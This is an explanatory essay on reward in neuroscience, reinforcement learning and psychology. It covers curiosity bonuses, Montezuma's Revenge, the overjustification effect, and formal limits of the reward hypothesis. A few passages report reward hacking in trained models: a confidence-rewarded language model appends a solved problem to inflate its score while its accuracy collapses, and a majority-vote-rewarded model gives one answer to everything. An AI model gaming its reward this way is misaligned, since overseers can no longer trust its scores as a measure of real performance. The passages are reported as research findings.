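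### One brain signal, one scale?

If the same dopamine neurons respond to water and to the promise of information, the brain may measure the value of both on one scale, often called a common currency. The strongest evidence for this comes from the lateral habenula, a small region that influences dopamine neurons. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that many neurons there fired less as an offer's total value rose, whether the value came from juice or information. When they briefly applied electrical stimulation to the region while a monkey was looking at the second offer, the monkey became less likely to choose it. The effect was equivalent to reducing the offer by 0.164 ml of juice for one monkey and 0.036 ml for the other.

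The two values are more separate in other brain areas. In the pallidum, which sends signals to the lateral habenula, some neurons responded to juice but not information, and others did the reverse. Blanchard and colleagues found that neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex did not generally add the two values together, although the monkeys did so when choosing. In mice, some neurons in this area responded to both information and water, but the two response patterns were distinct.

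Brain scans can make separate signals for reward and information look like one. In *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information*, Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and colleagues (2022) scanned 20 people as they chose among three decks of cards for points. At first, two regions of the prefrontal cortex each seemed to track both reward and information. But reward and information are related in such a game, because choosing an unfamiliar deck to learn about it often means passing up the deck with the best results so far, so a region that tracks only reward will seem to respond to information too. Once the researchers had removed this overlap statistically, one region tracked only reward and the other only information. The two signals came together in the striatum. However, the information in this game could help with later choices, so the result may not apply to information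 that has no use.

These findings suggest that the brain values information and reward at least partly separately, then combines the two values when it has to choose. The combined signal puts them on a shared scale only in the limited sense that a monkey can trade juice for information, which its choices had already shown. It doesn't establish that information is worth a fixed amount of juice. The amount of juice monkeys would give up changed with the size of the stakes and with how early the information came. It might also change with thirst, which raises the value of juice but perhaps not of information.

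## How intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are combined

A monkey that gives up juice for early news trades one kind of reward for another, and researchers have to infer the rate from its choices. The designer of an artificial agent has to choose the rate. The usual method is to add the two rewards:

r = r_ext + λ r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, such as points in a game, r_int is the intrinsic bonus, and λ is the bonus's weight. Yu and colleagues write the formula as λr_int + (1 − λ)r_ext, which is equivalent once the weight is converted. A λ of 0.2 in their version corresponds to 0.25 in the first formula.

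### What can go wrong with a sum

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) for Atari games, where N̂ is the pseudo-count of the current screen. A new screen earns 0.5, a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 earns about 0.05, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earns 0.005. They chose the 0.05 after trying a rough range of values. Whether the bonus is large depends on how many points the game gives and how often, so a weight that suits one game may be useless in another.

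The bonus also shrinks as the agent learns, while the points stay the same. By the time an agent has learned to expect a bonus of 0.5 in a room, most of that bonus is gone, so its value function is always slightly out of date.

The most serious problem is that the policy with the highest sum of points and bonus may not earn the most points. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small map where an agent earned 1 point for every step it spent at a spot near the top. A corridor at the bottom had dots that moved to new positions in every episode, so they always looked a little unfamiliar. An agent with a novelty bonus kept returning to the corridor and did worse than an agent that received only the points. Waiting for the bonus to fade would not have helped, because the dots kept moving.

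The same thing seems to happen in ordinary games. Across 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimated a 0.49 probability that an agent with the bonus would outscore one without it. They also tried several weights for the bonus on a selection of games, and none worked consistently; one weight helped a lot in James Bond but hurt performance in Yars' Revenge.

### Adjusting the weight during training

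Normalising is one remedy for differences in scale. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic return varies, which let them use one weight for several games. But normalising can counteract the natural fading of curiosity. If every bonus becomes ten times smaller and the estimate shrinks by the same factor, the division restores the bonuses to their earlier size.

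A designer can instead fade the bonus out on a schedule, so the agent explores early and pursues points later. Chen and colleagues found that this worked better overall than a constant weight. In some games, though, the agent needed to explore more toward the end of training, and a fixed schedule cannot adjust for that.

Their own method lets the points decide. It trains two policies, one on points alone and one on the reward

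r = (1 + α) r_ext + r_int

If the second policy earns fewer points than the first, α rises and the bonus matters less, and if it earns more, α falls. The best possible score would be a better comparison, but it isn't known in advance, so the method uses a policy that is still learning. With this method, the probability of beating an agent trained on points alone rose from 0.49 to 0.65. Most of the improvement came from games where the bonus had been a distraction. In games where the bonus already helped, the method did about as well as a constant weight with normalised points. With a different curiosity bonus, the gains were less consistent, so the method may still need some tuning.

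### Separate predictions for points and novelty

Because a return is a sum of rewards, an agent can predict the extrinsic and intrinsic parts separately and add the predictions, V = V_ext + V_int. Each part can then have its own discount. Burda and colleagues used 0.999 for points and 0.99 for novelty. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.999 and less than 1% at 0.99, so the agent could plan for distant points while seeking only nearby novelty. Raising the discount for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the scores, but also raising the discount for novelty made them worse.

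The two predictions can also treat the end of a game differently. Burda and colleagues describe a player attempting a dangerous jump toward what may be a secret room. If she expected no intrinsic reward after the game ended, she would be too cautious, since she can start again and find the room later. So they let the intrinsic return continue into the next game. They stopped the return from points at the end of each game, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. When both returns stopped at the end of the game, predicting them separately brought no benefit.

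DeepMind's Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) took the separation further by using one neural network for points and another for novelty. It trained 32 policies, each with its own weight on novelty and its own discount. At the start of every game, a simple rule picked one of the 32, favouring those that had recently scored well. The rule was based only on points, so the agent sought novelty to the extent that doing so raised its score in that game. Agent57 was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set.

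Language models can also be trained with separate discounts. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues discounted the reward for a correct answer by the length of the reasoning, but did not discount the reward for formatting the answer correctly. With a discount of 0.9999 per token (a word or part of one), the reward for a correct answer is 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.61 after 5,000. This encourages shorter reasoning without encouraging the model to skip the formatting. The model's reasoning became shorter, and it stayed about as accurate on maths problems. Ayoub and colleagues call the formatting reward intrinsic, although it does not reward the model for learning anything.

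### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, researchers tested most of these ideas on one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The player explores an underground building full of traps, looking for keys and treasure. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player may take hundreds of steps between rewards. An average person scores 4,753 points.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most agents before 2016 | close to 0 |
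| Visit-count bonus, 2016 | 3,700 |
| No bonus, 2018 | 2,497 |
| Bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, 2018 | 400 |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | 8,152 |
| Agent57, 2020 | 9,352 |
| MEME, 2022 | 12,437 |

With the count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent went through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points. A 2018 agent without a bonus shows that part of the early failure was due to too little training. An agent moving at random finds the first key only once every few hundred thousand steps, but the 2018 agent trained on nearly two billion frames.

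The agent rewarded for prediction errors had the same training as the one with random network distillation, but it ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to randomly repeat the agent's last action. This unintentionally created a noisy-television problem, because the agent could not predict which room it would be in next when it was near a doorway.

Once an agent trained with random network distillation had all the points it could reliably get, it spent its time jumping back and forth over a rolling skull, probably because it had few similar experiences before. It also rarely finished the first level. The exit is behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once. To leave, a player must save two keys by passing up easier doors that give points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus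 for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points.

Later programs needed less practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME reached its score in one billion frames, while Agent57 had about 200 points after the same number. In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues reported a much higher average score, more than 43,000, for Go-Explore, which used no novelty bonus. It kept a list of the places it had found, returned to one by restoring a saved game, and explored from there. So part of the difficulty was getting back to the edge of the known area, which a novelty bonus does not directly help with.

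### Bonuses that cancel, in a long game

In theory, a designer can stop a bonus from distracting the agent by giving the bonus the potential form, which leaves the best policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes how to convert any bonus into this form. The basic version gives the agent its bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all at the last step.

Because of the discount, the later deduction has to be larger than the bonus it cancels. With a discount of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. This causes little trouble in a small grid, but Montezuma's Revenge has long episodes. When Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the method there in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, the agent never scored a point. A version that deducted each bonus one step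 later worked better but still did worse than the bonus with no deduction, because a bonus that the agent loses almost immediately gives it little reason to explore.

Forbes and colleagues also tested fading the bonus. Their agent did well while the bonus shrank, then got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. But in Chen and colleagues' hardest games, a faded bonus did about as well as a constant one, so the effect of fading may depend on the schedule.

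Forbes and colleagues propose a method that adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change the agent's preference. If an action is likely to bring fewer points than the agent's usual behaviour, the method reduces the bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If the action is at least as good for points, the method raises the bonus where necessary. This requires good predictions of points, which the agent doesn't have early on. Only a version that phased in the correction beat the plain bonus by a statistically significant margin, over 20 runs of each.

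### Agents with curiosity alone

Setting the weight on points to zero shows what the intrinsic bonus does by itself. In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents this way in 54 environments, and the agents beat random play in most Atari games. The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agents, because it can reveal the goal. For example, an agent that earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive would score well at Breakout.

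Scores still rose, for reasons that differ from game to game. In Breakout, curious agents keep the ball in play partly because each brick they remove leaves a more complicated wall, which is harder to predict. In Super Mario Bros., agents find new scenery by moving further along the level, and one trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, keys open doors to new rooms. With random network distillation and no reward for points, four out of five runs reached a best score of 6,700, but scores did not stay high because picking up a key became less rewarding as it grew familiar.

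An agent driven by curiosity does not necessarily play to win. In Pong, a curious agent's games against the computer's player grew longer while its score levelled off, because it had learned to keep the ball bouncing.

Burda and colleagues also added points back in five games where points are rare, with a weight of 1 on points and 0.01 on curiosity. Without any tuning, average scores rose in four of the games. In Private Eye the average fell from about 5,000 to 3,000, although each average covered only three runs.

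### Language models

A similar problem arises when a language model is trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Once the model finds a method that usually works, the reward does little to encourage it to try others. In 2025 Runpeng Dai and colleagues added two curiosity bonuses to this reward. One was larger when the model had assigned a low probability to its own answer, and the other was larger when several predictions of the answer's value differed. The bonuses raised scores on the AIME, an American maths competition, by about three percentage points.

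In 2025, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues removed the outside reward and rewarded a model only for confidence, measured by how far its next-token probabilities were from being equal. A small model trained this way on maths problems without their answers improved at maths about as much as one trained with the answers, and improved more at writing code.

Zhao's reward is nearly the opposite of curiosity, because it goes to answers the model is sure of, while Dai's first bonus goes to answers the model finds unlikely. Confidence can still be a useful guide, because a model is right more often when it is sure. But rewarding confidence can also make the model more confident without making it more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues measured confidence with a fixed copy of the original model, the trained model learned to add an easy, already solved problem to its answers. Its measured confidence rose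 while its accuracy collapsed.

Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found a similar collapse when they rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. If the model answers a question ten times and gives 12 six times and 15 four times, each answer of 12 earns a reward. At first this worked about as well as training with correct answers. After longer training, the model gave the same answer to every question, which earns full reward every time.

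Some of the early gains also had little to do with what the reward measured. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese maths model, with several rewards and tested it on a standard set of 500 problems:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| For correct answers | 29.1 |
| For incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| At random | 21.4 |

Other families of models, such as Llama, gained little or nothing from random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen often reasoned by writing code, which made it more accurate, and that training with random rewards made it do this more often. This can happen because the training method limits how far each update can go, and the limit happens to reinforce what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed the limit, the gains disappeared.

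Qwen may also have seen the test problems during training. When Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only rewards for correct answers steadily improved its performance. A gain from a confidence reward is therefore hard to interpret unless the same model has also been trained with random rewards, preferably on problems it cannot have memorised.

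### Payment and unpaid play

Psychologists have tested what happens when people are rewarded for an activity and the reward is then removed. In 1971 Edward Deci had 24 students work on a block puzzle in three sessions. In the second session, half of them earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Deci left the room for eight minutes during each session, and the students could continue with the puzzle or read magazines. In these eight minutes, the paid group spent an average of 248 seconds on the puzzle in the first session and 199 in the third, while the unpaid group went from 214 to 242. With only 12 people in each group, this was weak evidence that payment reduced the time students later chose to spend on the puzzle.

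Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a stronger experiment in 1973, with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing. Some agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and some received nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers watched how the children spent their free time. Those who had expected the certificate drew for 8.6% of that time, compared with 18.1% for those who got it as a surprise and 16.7% for those who got nothing.

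In 2010 Kou Murayama and colleagues used brain scans to study how paying people for a task affects their later motivation to do it. They asked 28 people to stop a stopwatch as close as possible to five seconds, and paid half of them for each success. When left alone afterwards, the paid group played with the stopwatch less than the unpaid group. During the first session, success had produced more activity than failure in the striatum of both groups, and the difference was larger in the paid group. In a second session, when nobody was paid, the difference persisted in the unpaid group but almost vanished in the paid group.

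Reviews of such experiments have reached different conclusions. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 of them in 1994 and found that rewards in general did not reduce intrinsic motivation. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 and found that many rewards did. They argued that the earlier review had hidden the effect by including dull tasks, where people have little interest to lose. Their estimates of how rewards change later unpaid activity, in standard deviations, were:

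| Reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| Expected, for doing the task | −0.40 |
| Expected, for completing it | −0.36 |
| Expected, for doing it well | −0.28 |
| Unexpected | 0.01 |
| Praise | +0.33 |

The first four rows cover rewards such as money and prizes, which did more harm with children than with students. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 with a review that separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They too found a negative effect when people expected a prize for an interesting task and the prize depended little on how well they did. On dull tasks, rewards increased later activity. So the two sides agree about the basic case and disagree mainly about rewards for doing well, and about how much we can learn about school or work from a few minutes of free time in a laboratory.

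### What a sum predicts instead

Suppose solving a puzzle is worth 1 for its own sake, and payment adds another 1. A paid person's reward is 2 while the payment lasts. Afterwards it is 1, the same as for someone who was never paid. If they learn a value for the puzzle with a learning rate of 0.5, that value falls from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and so on after payment stops, but never below 1. A weighted sum therefore predicts that people will play at least as much after payment as they would have without it.

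Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards could still add together if the intrinsic part is a novelty bonus, because people who practise more for money would use up more of the bonus and get bored. This might explain some of Deci's result. It doesn't explain the certificate result, since all the children had a similar drawing session, or the stopwatch result, since both groups had the same number of turns in the scanner.

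Another possibility is that people judge rewards by the range they are used to, as in the experiments with symbols worth 1 or 10 points. If success is worth 1 and the money 3, the range grows from 1 to 4, and success without money feels a quarter as rewarding as it did before. This explanation fits the brain scans well. But a surprise certificate should widen the range too, and the children who got one kept drawing.

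The surprise certificate is easier to explain if payment changes what people believe about the activity. Suppose a child thinks a new game is equally likely to be fun or dull, and adults offer prizes for 80% of dull games and 20% of fun ones. An offer lowers the probability that the game is fun from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. A child who gets a surprise prize afterwards learns nothing from it about why they started playing. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published a model of this kind in 2003. It works best for activities that people don't know well, but the children in Lepper's study already knew that they liked drawing. To lose interest, they would have had to doubt their own experience or conclude that they were now drawing for the prize.

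Deci and Ryan's explanation is that people need to feel competent and in control of what they do. Praise tells them they are good at something, while a prize offered in advance makes the activity feel like somebody else's idea. In a formula, the intrinsic part would need a multiplier c that depends on how free the activity feels:

r = r_ext + c r_int

If c falls from 1 to 0.5 when payment begins and stays there when it ends, the puzzle is worth 1.5 with a payment of 1 and 0.5 afterwards. The person works harder while paid and then plays less without the money, as in the experiments. This explanation requires c to stay low after payment ends, so the reward for the same puzzle depends on the person's history as well as the puzzle. The theory does not specify how quickly c recovers, and an experiment with one free period soon after the last payment cannot measure this.

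## Whether one number can express a goal

The formulas for combining curiosity with points, or play with payment, all produce one number. In 2004 Sutton proposed that one number is enough for any goal. His reward hypothesis, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute quotes, is that having any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The scalar signal is the reward, expressed as a single number.

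That wording makes three assumptions. Taking the expected value assumes that a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes. Taking a sum assumes that a whole life is worth the total of its moments. Using a scalar signal assumes that hunger, pain and curiosity can be put on the same scale.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) separately propose that intelligence, including perception, language and memory, serves to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. They suggest that even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

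Either claim could be true without the other. Hunger might be enough to make a squirrel clever even if reward cannot express some other goals. Reward might express every goal even if no agent ever became intelligent by pursuing a goal expressed that way.

### A goal that no single-step reward can express

Suppose an editor accepts British or American spelling, but not a mixture. An agent keeps alternating between writing "colour" and "centre", and its state is the word it has to write next. It can use the British spelling (a) or the American spelling (b) each time, so the acceptable policies are "always a" and "always b".

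Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some goals of this kind have no matching reward function if the reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Researchers call this a Markov reward. In their own two-state example, the agent must choose a different action in each state. They also mention the goal of always moving in the same direction on a grid. The same argument covers the spelling goal:

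1. Suppose some reward function makes both "always a" and "always b" optimal.
2. Then a must be a best action in both states, since otherwise the agent could do better by changing its action in one of them.
3. For the same reason, b must be a best action in both states.
4. Whether an action is best in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.
5. An agent that mixes a and b therefore takes a best action in every state, so the mixtures are optimal too.

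Perhaps the two consistent policies need not be equally good, as long as both beat the mixtures. This doesn't work either. Here is one attempt, ignoring the discount:

| Policy | Reward for "colour" | Reward for "centre" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always British | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Always American | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| British, then American | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| American, then British | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The two consistent policies use the same four rewards as the two mixtures, so each pair adds up to 8. The two totals are equal whatever rewards the designer picks, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than both mixtures. A discount doesn't change this, because it shrinks the rewards for "centre" by the same factor in every row.

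Abel and colleagues tested how often a reward function cannot express a goal. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward function. Sets of very different policies were harder to express.

They also give an efficient method that finds a matching reward function or shows that none exists. McGill University lecture slides titled *Reward is Enough* cite their paper for the claim that finding the right reward can be "surprisingly easy". But the method requires a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and a designer who has both has little need for an agent that learns. A goal may also have a matching reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

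### Adding memory

The spelling problem disappears if the state includes the style the agent used last. "Centre" then becomes two states, one after a British spelling and one after an American spelling. The designer can give a reward of 1 when the agent repeats its last style and 0 when it switches. From the second word on, a consistent agent earns 1 at every step and an agent that alternates earns nothing.

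The agent needs only one bit of memory here, but other goals need much more. If the editor never wanted to see the same sentence twice, the agent would have to remember every sentence. After 20 choices between two options, there are more than a million possible histories. An agent that treats each history as a separate state will rarely encounter the same one twice, so it has little chance to learn from repetition.

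### Five conditions

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, the agent never prefers the other policy's histories. Two policies that produce the same histories are therefore equally good, so a goal cannot depend on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches.

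"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" proves that a reward function and a discount can match a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The discount lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or likes both equally. | It can compare an apple with a banana. |
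| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | If it prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, it prefers an apple to chocolate. |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third option to both sides doesn't change a preference. | If it prefers an apple to a banana, it prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to one for a banana or chocolate. |
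| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | A 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate might be as good as a banana. |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by that step's discount. | If a sunny holiday is worth 10 more than a rainy one, it is worth 9 more after a flight with a discount of 0.9. |

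The first four conditions guarantee that every history h has a value u(h), and that a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes. A designer could then reward each step by how much it raises the value of the history so far, but calculating that reward may require remembering everything. With temporal indifference, it doesn't. If t is a step and h is the history that follows it, then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

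The spelling goal breaks this condition because the agent should prefer "centre" after "colour" but "center" after "color". A discount is never negative, so it can shrink the difference between two histories but cannot reverse it.

The scale of the rewards is arbitrary, as it is with game scores. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to expressions in a language and preferences to what those expressions mean. We can't interpret a reward of 7 without knowing which preferences it represents.

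### Chess passes

A chess player who cares only about the result meets all five conditions. The player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, and a gamble between winning and losing is exactly as good as a certain draw at some chance of winning. That chance is one half if a win, draw and loss are worth 1, 0 and −1, and one third if they are worth 3, 1 and 0, as in football.

Temporal indifference requires a discount of 1. If the discount were 0.99 per move, a certain win in 60 moves would be worth 0.55. A 90% chance of winning in 30 moves, with a 10% chance of losing, would be worth 0.74 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.59. The player would take the risk, although someone who cared only about winning would not. So the discount is part of the goal, not just a convenience for the learning method.

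Even in chess, the designer has to reward the right event. A player who needs only a draw in the last game to win a match may turn down a risky chance to win that game. The value of winning a game then depends on the results of earlier games, so a reward for winning the match expresses the player's goal better than a fixed reward for each game.

### Can an animal trade its needs?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues that animals have several objectives that do not reduce to one. They argue, for example, that a single reward signal could not combine pain, which calls for an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days.

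A single number can express urgency. If touching a hot stone subtracts 100 a minute from total reward and hunger subtracts 1, an animal that maximises the total will move its paw before looking for food. The brain may have partly separate systems for pain, but their outputs could still contribute to one total.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that even if the brain measures rewards on a common scale, their relative values change, since water is worth more to a thirsty animal. The homeostatic drive formula already allows for this by making reward depend on the state of the body. Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that reward can describe an animal's goals, but they accept that having many drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis.

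Their stronger objection concerns limits. An animal dies if its temperature or water level gets too high or too low, so it may treat a need as something to keep within limits. Suppose an animal wants as many berries as possible while keeping its average risk of death at or below 1% a day. A day in a meadow yields 10 berries with a 2% risk, and a day in a wood yields 4 with no risk. The best plan is to visit each on half of all days, for a daily average of 7 berries and a 1% risk.

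No single reward makes that plan better than all the others. If the reward subtracts k berries for each percentage point of risk, a day in the meadow is worth 10 − 2k and a day in the wood is worth 4. The animal should always choose the meadow when k is below 3 and the wood when k is above 3. When k is exactly 3, every plan is equally good, including plans that break the limit.

The goal violates independence. If the animal had to choose one place for every day, it would prefer the wood, because the meadow is too dangerous. But if it were already going to spend a random half of its days in the wood, it would prefer the meadow for the rest. Under independence, its preference should not change, because those days in the wood are the same in both options.

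This is a valid counterexample, but animals probably don't have such a goal. Nothing special happens to an animal when its risk of death rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, so evolution is unlikely to have produced a sharp limit on average risk. A penalty that rises steeply as the body nears a dangerous state would protect an animal about as well, and one number can express that penalty.

Hamidi and Deacon also count the lack of a common scale for ranking species as a failure of completeness. They say they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms, and this argument doesn't refute it, because the hypothesis requires a grasshopper to rank its own possible lives, not to rank itself against grass. Their point that organisms only need to get by doesn't rule out a single reward either. The reward could be 1 for reproducing and 0 for failing, which would treat all the ways of succeeding as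 equally good.

### People's values

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that human values pose a more serious threat to completeness, because people may be unable to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. Being unable to compare two things is different from liking them equally. Suppose someone cannot choose between careers in medicine and music. If they valued the two exactly equally, an extra £100 a year for the doctor should make them choose medicine. If it doesn't, they have no exact rate at which to trade one career for the other.

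Choosing a career doesn't prove that a person found it better than the alternatives. If people haven't ranked their options, a designer who turns their values into a reward function has to rank the options for them.

The paper also cites a problem for independence that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair without an 89% chance of £1 million in each, so by independence the preference should stay the same.

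Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from how they behave when pursuing them. That explains choices made by mistake, but some people stand by both choices. They might say that ending up with nothing would feel worse after turning down a certain million. We could then count the regret as part of the outcome, and independence would hold again. Like the memory in the spelling example, this saves the hypothesis by describing the situation in more detail. If we allow every such addition, the hypothesis rules out very little, though some goals still need far more detail than others.

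A group's majority preferences can violate transitivity even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank three chatbot answers, from best to worst, as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two people prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. No set of rewards can put x above y, y above z and z above x. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes this problem in reward models that learn from many people's pooled choices. Distinguishing the answers more finely cannot remove the cycle.

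### Pay that rises

People prefer rising payments even when the total is lower, which is a problem for models that add up rewards over time. Gershman explains this preference by the value people place on prediction errors, and also cites evidence that people prefer decreasing discomfort to increasing discomfort.

Suppose one job pays £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000 over three years, and another pays the same amounts in reverse. If reward is pay in thousands of pounds and the discount is 0.9 a year, the rising salary is worth 20 + 27 + 32.4 = 79.4 and the falling one is worth 83.2. The falling salary is worth more at any fixed discount below 1. A discount above 1 would make the rising one worth more, but the theorem doesn't allow it. It would also imply that people want to postpone a single bonus for as long as possible, whereas most would rather have it now.

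A reward that depends on last year's pay can reproduce the preference for a rising salary. If each year's reward is that year's pay plus half of any rise, or minus half of any fall, then without discounting the rising salary is worth 20 + 35 + 45 = 100 and the falling one is worth 40 + 25 + 15 = 80. Even a rising salary of 20, 28 and 36, which pays 6 less in total than the falling one, is worth 92. As in the spelling example, the state has to include something from the past, in this case last year's pay.

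People may also prefer a rising salary for more ordinary reasons than a liking for good surprises. It can be a sign of success, and it can stop them from spending too much early on. If so, they care about things other than money, which a reward based only on pay leaves out.

### Several rewards instead of one

Vamplew and colleagues recommend giving an agent a separate reward for each objective, partly because some reasonable compromises never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a self-driving car can take three routes. One scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and a balanced route scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced route's weighted sum is always 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5. A passenger who judged each route by its weaker score would choose the balanced one.

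However, a single reward does not have to be a weighted sum. The designer could track both scores and give the lower one as the reward at the end of the trip.

They also point out that no single number can represent some strict priorities. Suppose a factory robot should put safety first and consider output only when two options are equally safe. If it can make at most 1,000 parts, a penalty of 1,001 for an injury ensures that it never accepts a guaranteed injury to make more parts. But the expected penalty for a one-in-a-million risk of injury is only about 0.001, so the robot will accept that risk to make one more part. A robot with a strict priority would refuse, which violates continuity. But since nearly every movement carries some risk, that robot would also do almost nothing, which few designers would want.

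The practical case for separate rewards is stronger. If priorities change, an agent that predicts travel time, energy and harm separately can reweight them at once, while an agent that has learned only from their sum has to learn again. Separate predictions also make it easier to find out which trade-off led to a bad decision. Vamplew and colleagues think this matters for safety, and compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment about a machine that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

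*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines language models' medical answers, which a grader scores by adding up many criteria. A reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, and it is much easier to produce, so the score does not favor the harder task. Better weights might fix this, so the example shows that summing is risky, not that one number cannot express good medical advice.

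*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps groups of criteria separate during training, partly because averaging their scores can hide differences between answers. If two unrelated groups of scores each have a variance of 0.25, their equally weighted average has a variance of 0.125, which leaves the model less to learn from.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce some parts of intelligence, such as knowledge and imitation. They doubt that it could account for the full complexity of human language, because a speaker may want to persuade someone while keeping their trust. But losing trust makes later persuasion harder, so an agent that maximises the sum of future rewards already has a reason to protect that trust, and the example doesn't show that it needs a second reward.

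Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward is the general problem, and that solving it would also solve special cases such as multiple objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is itself a special case of several. They are right about what can be expressed, and Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Miura that several Markov rewards can express more than one can. But Bowling and colleagues add that several rewards can do this only by breaking at least one of the five conditions.

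*Three Dogmas* recommends keeping reward but staying open to other ways of stating goals, including logical rules. An agent with several rewards still has to choose one action at a time, so it needs a rule for comparing the rewards. If the resulting preferences meet the five conditions, a single reward would lead to the same choices. Otherwise, the designer should be able to name the condition they break and explain why the goal is still worth having.
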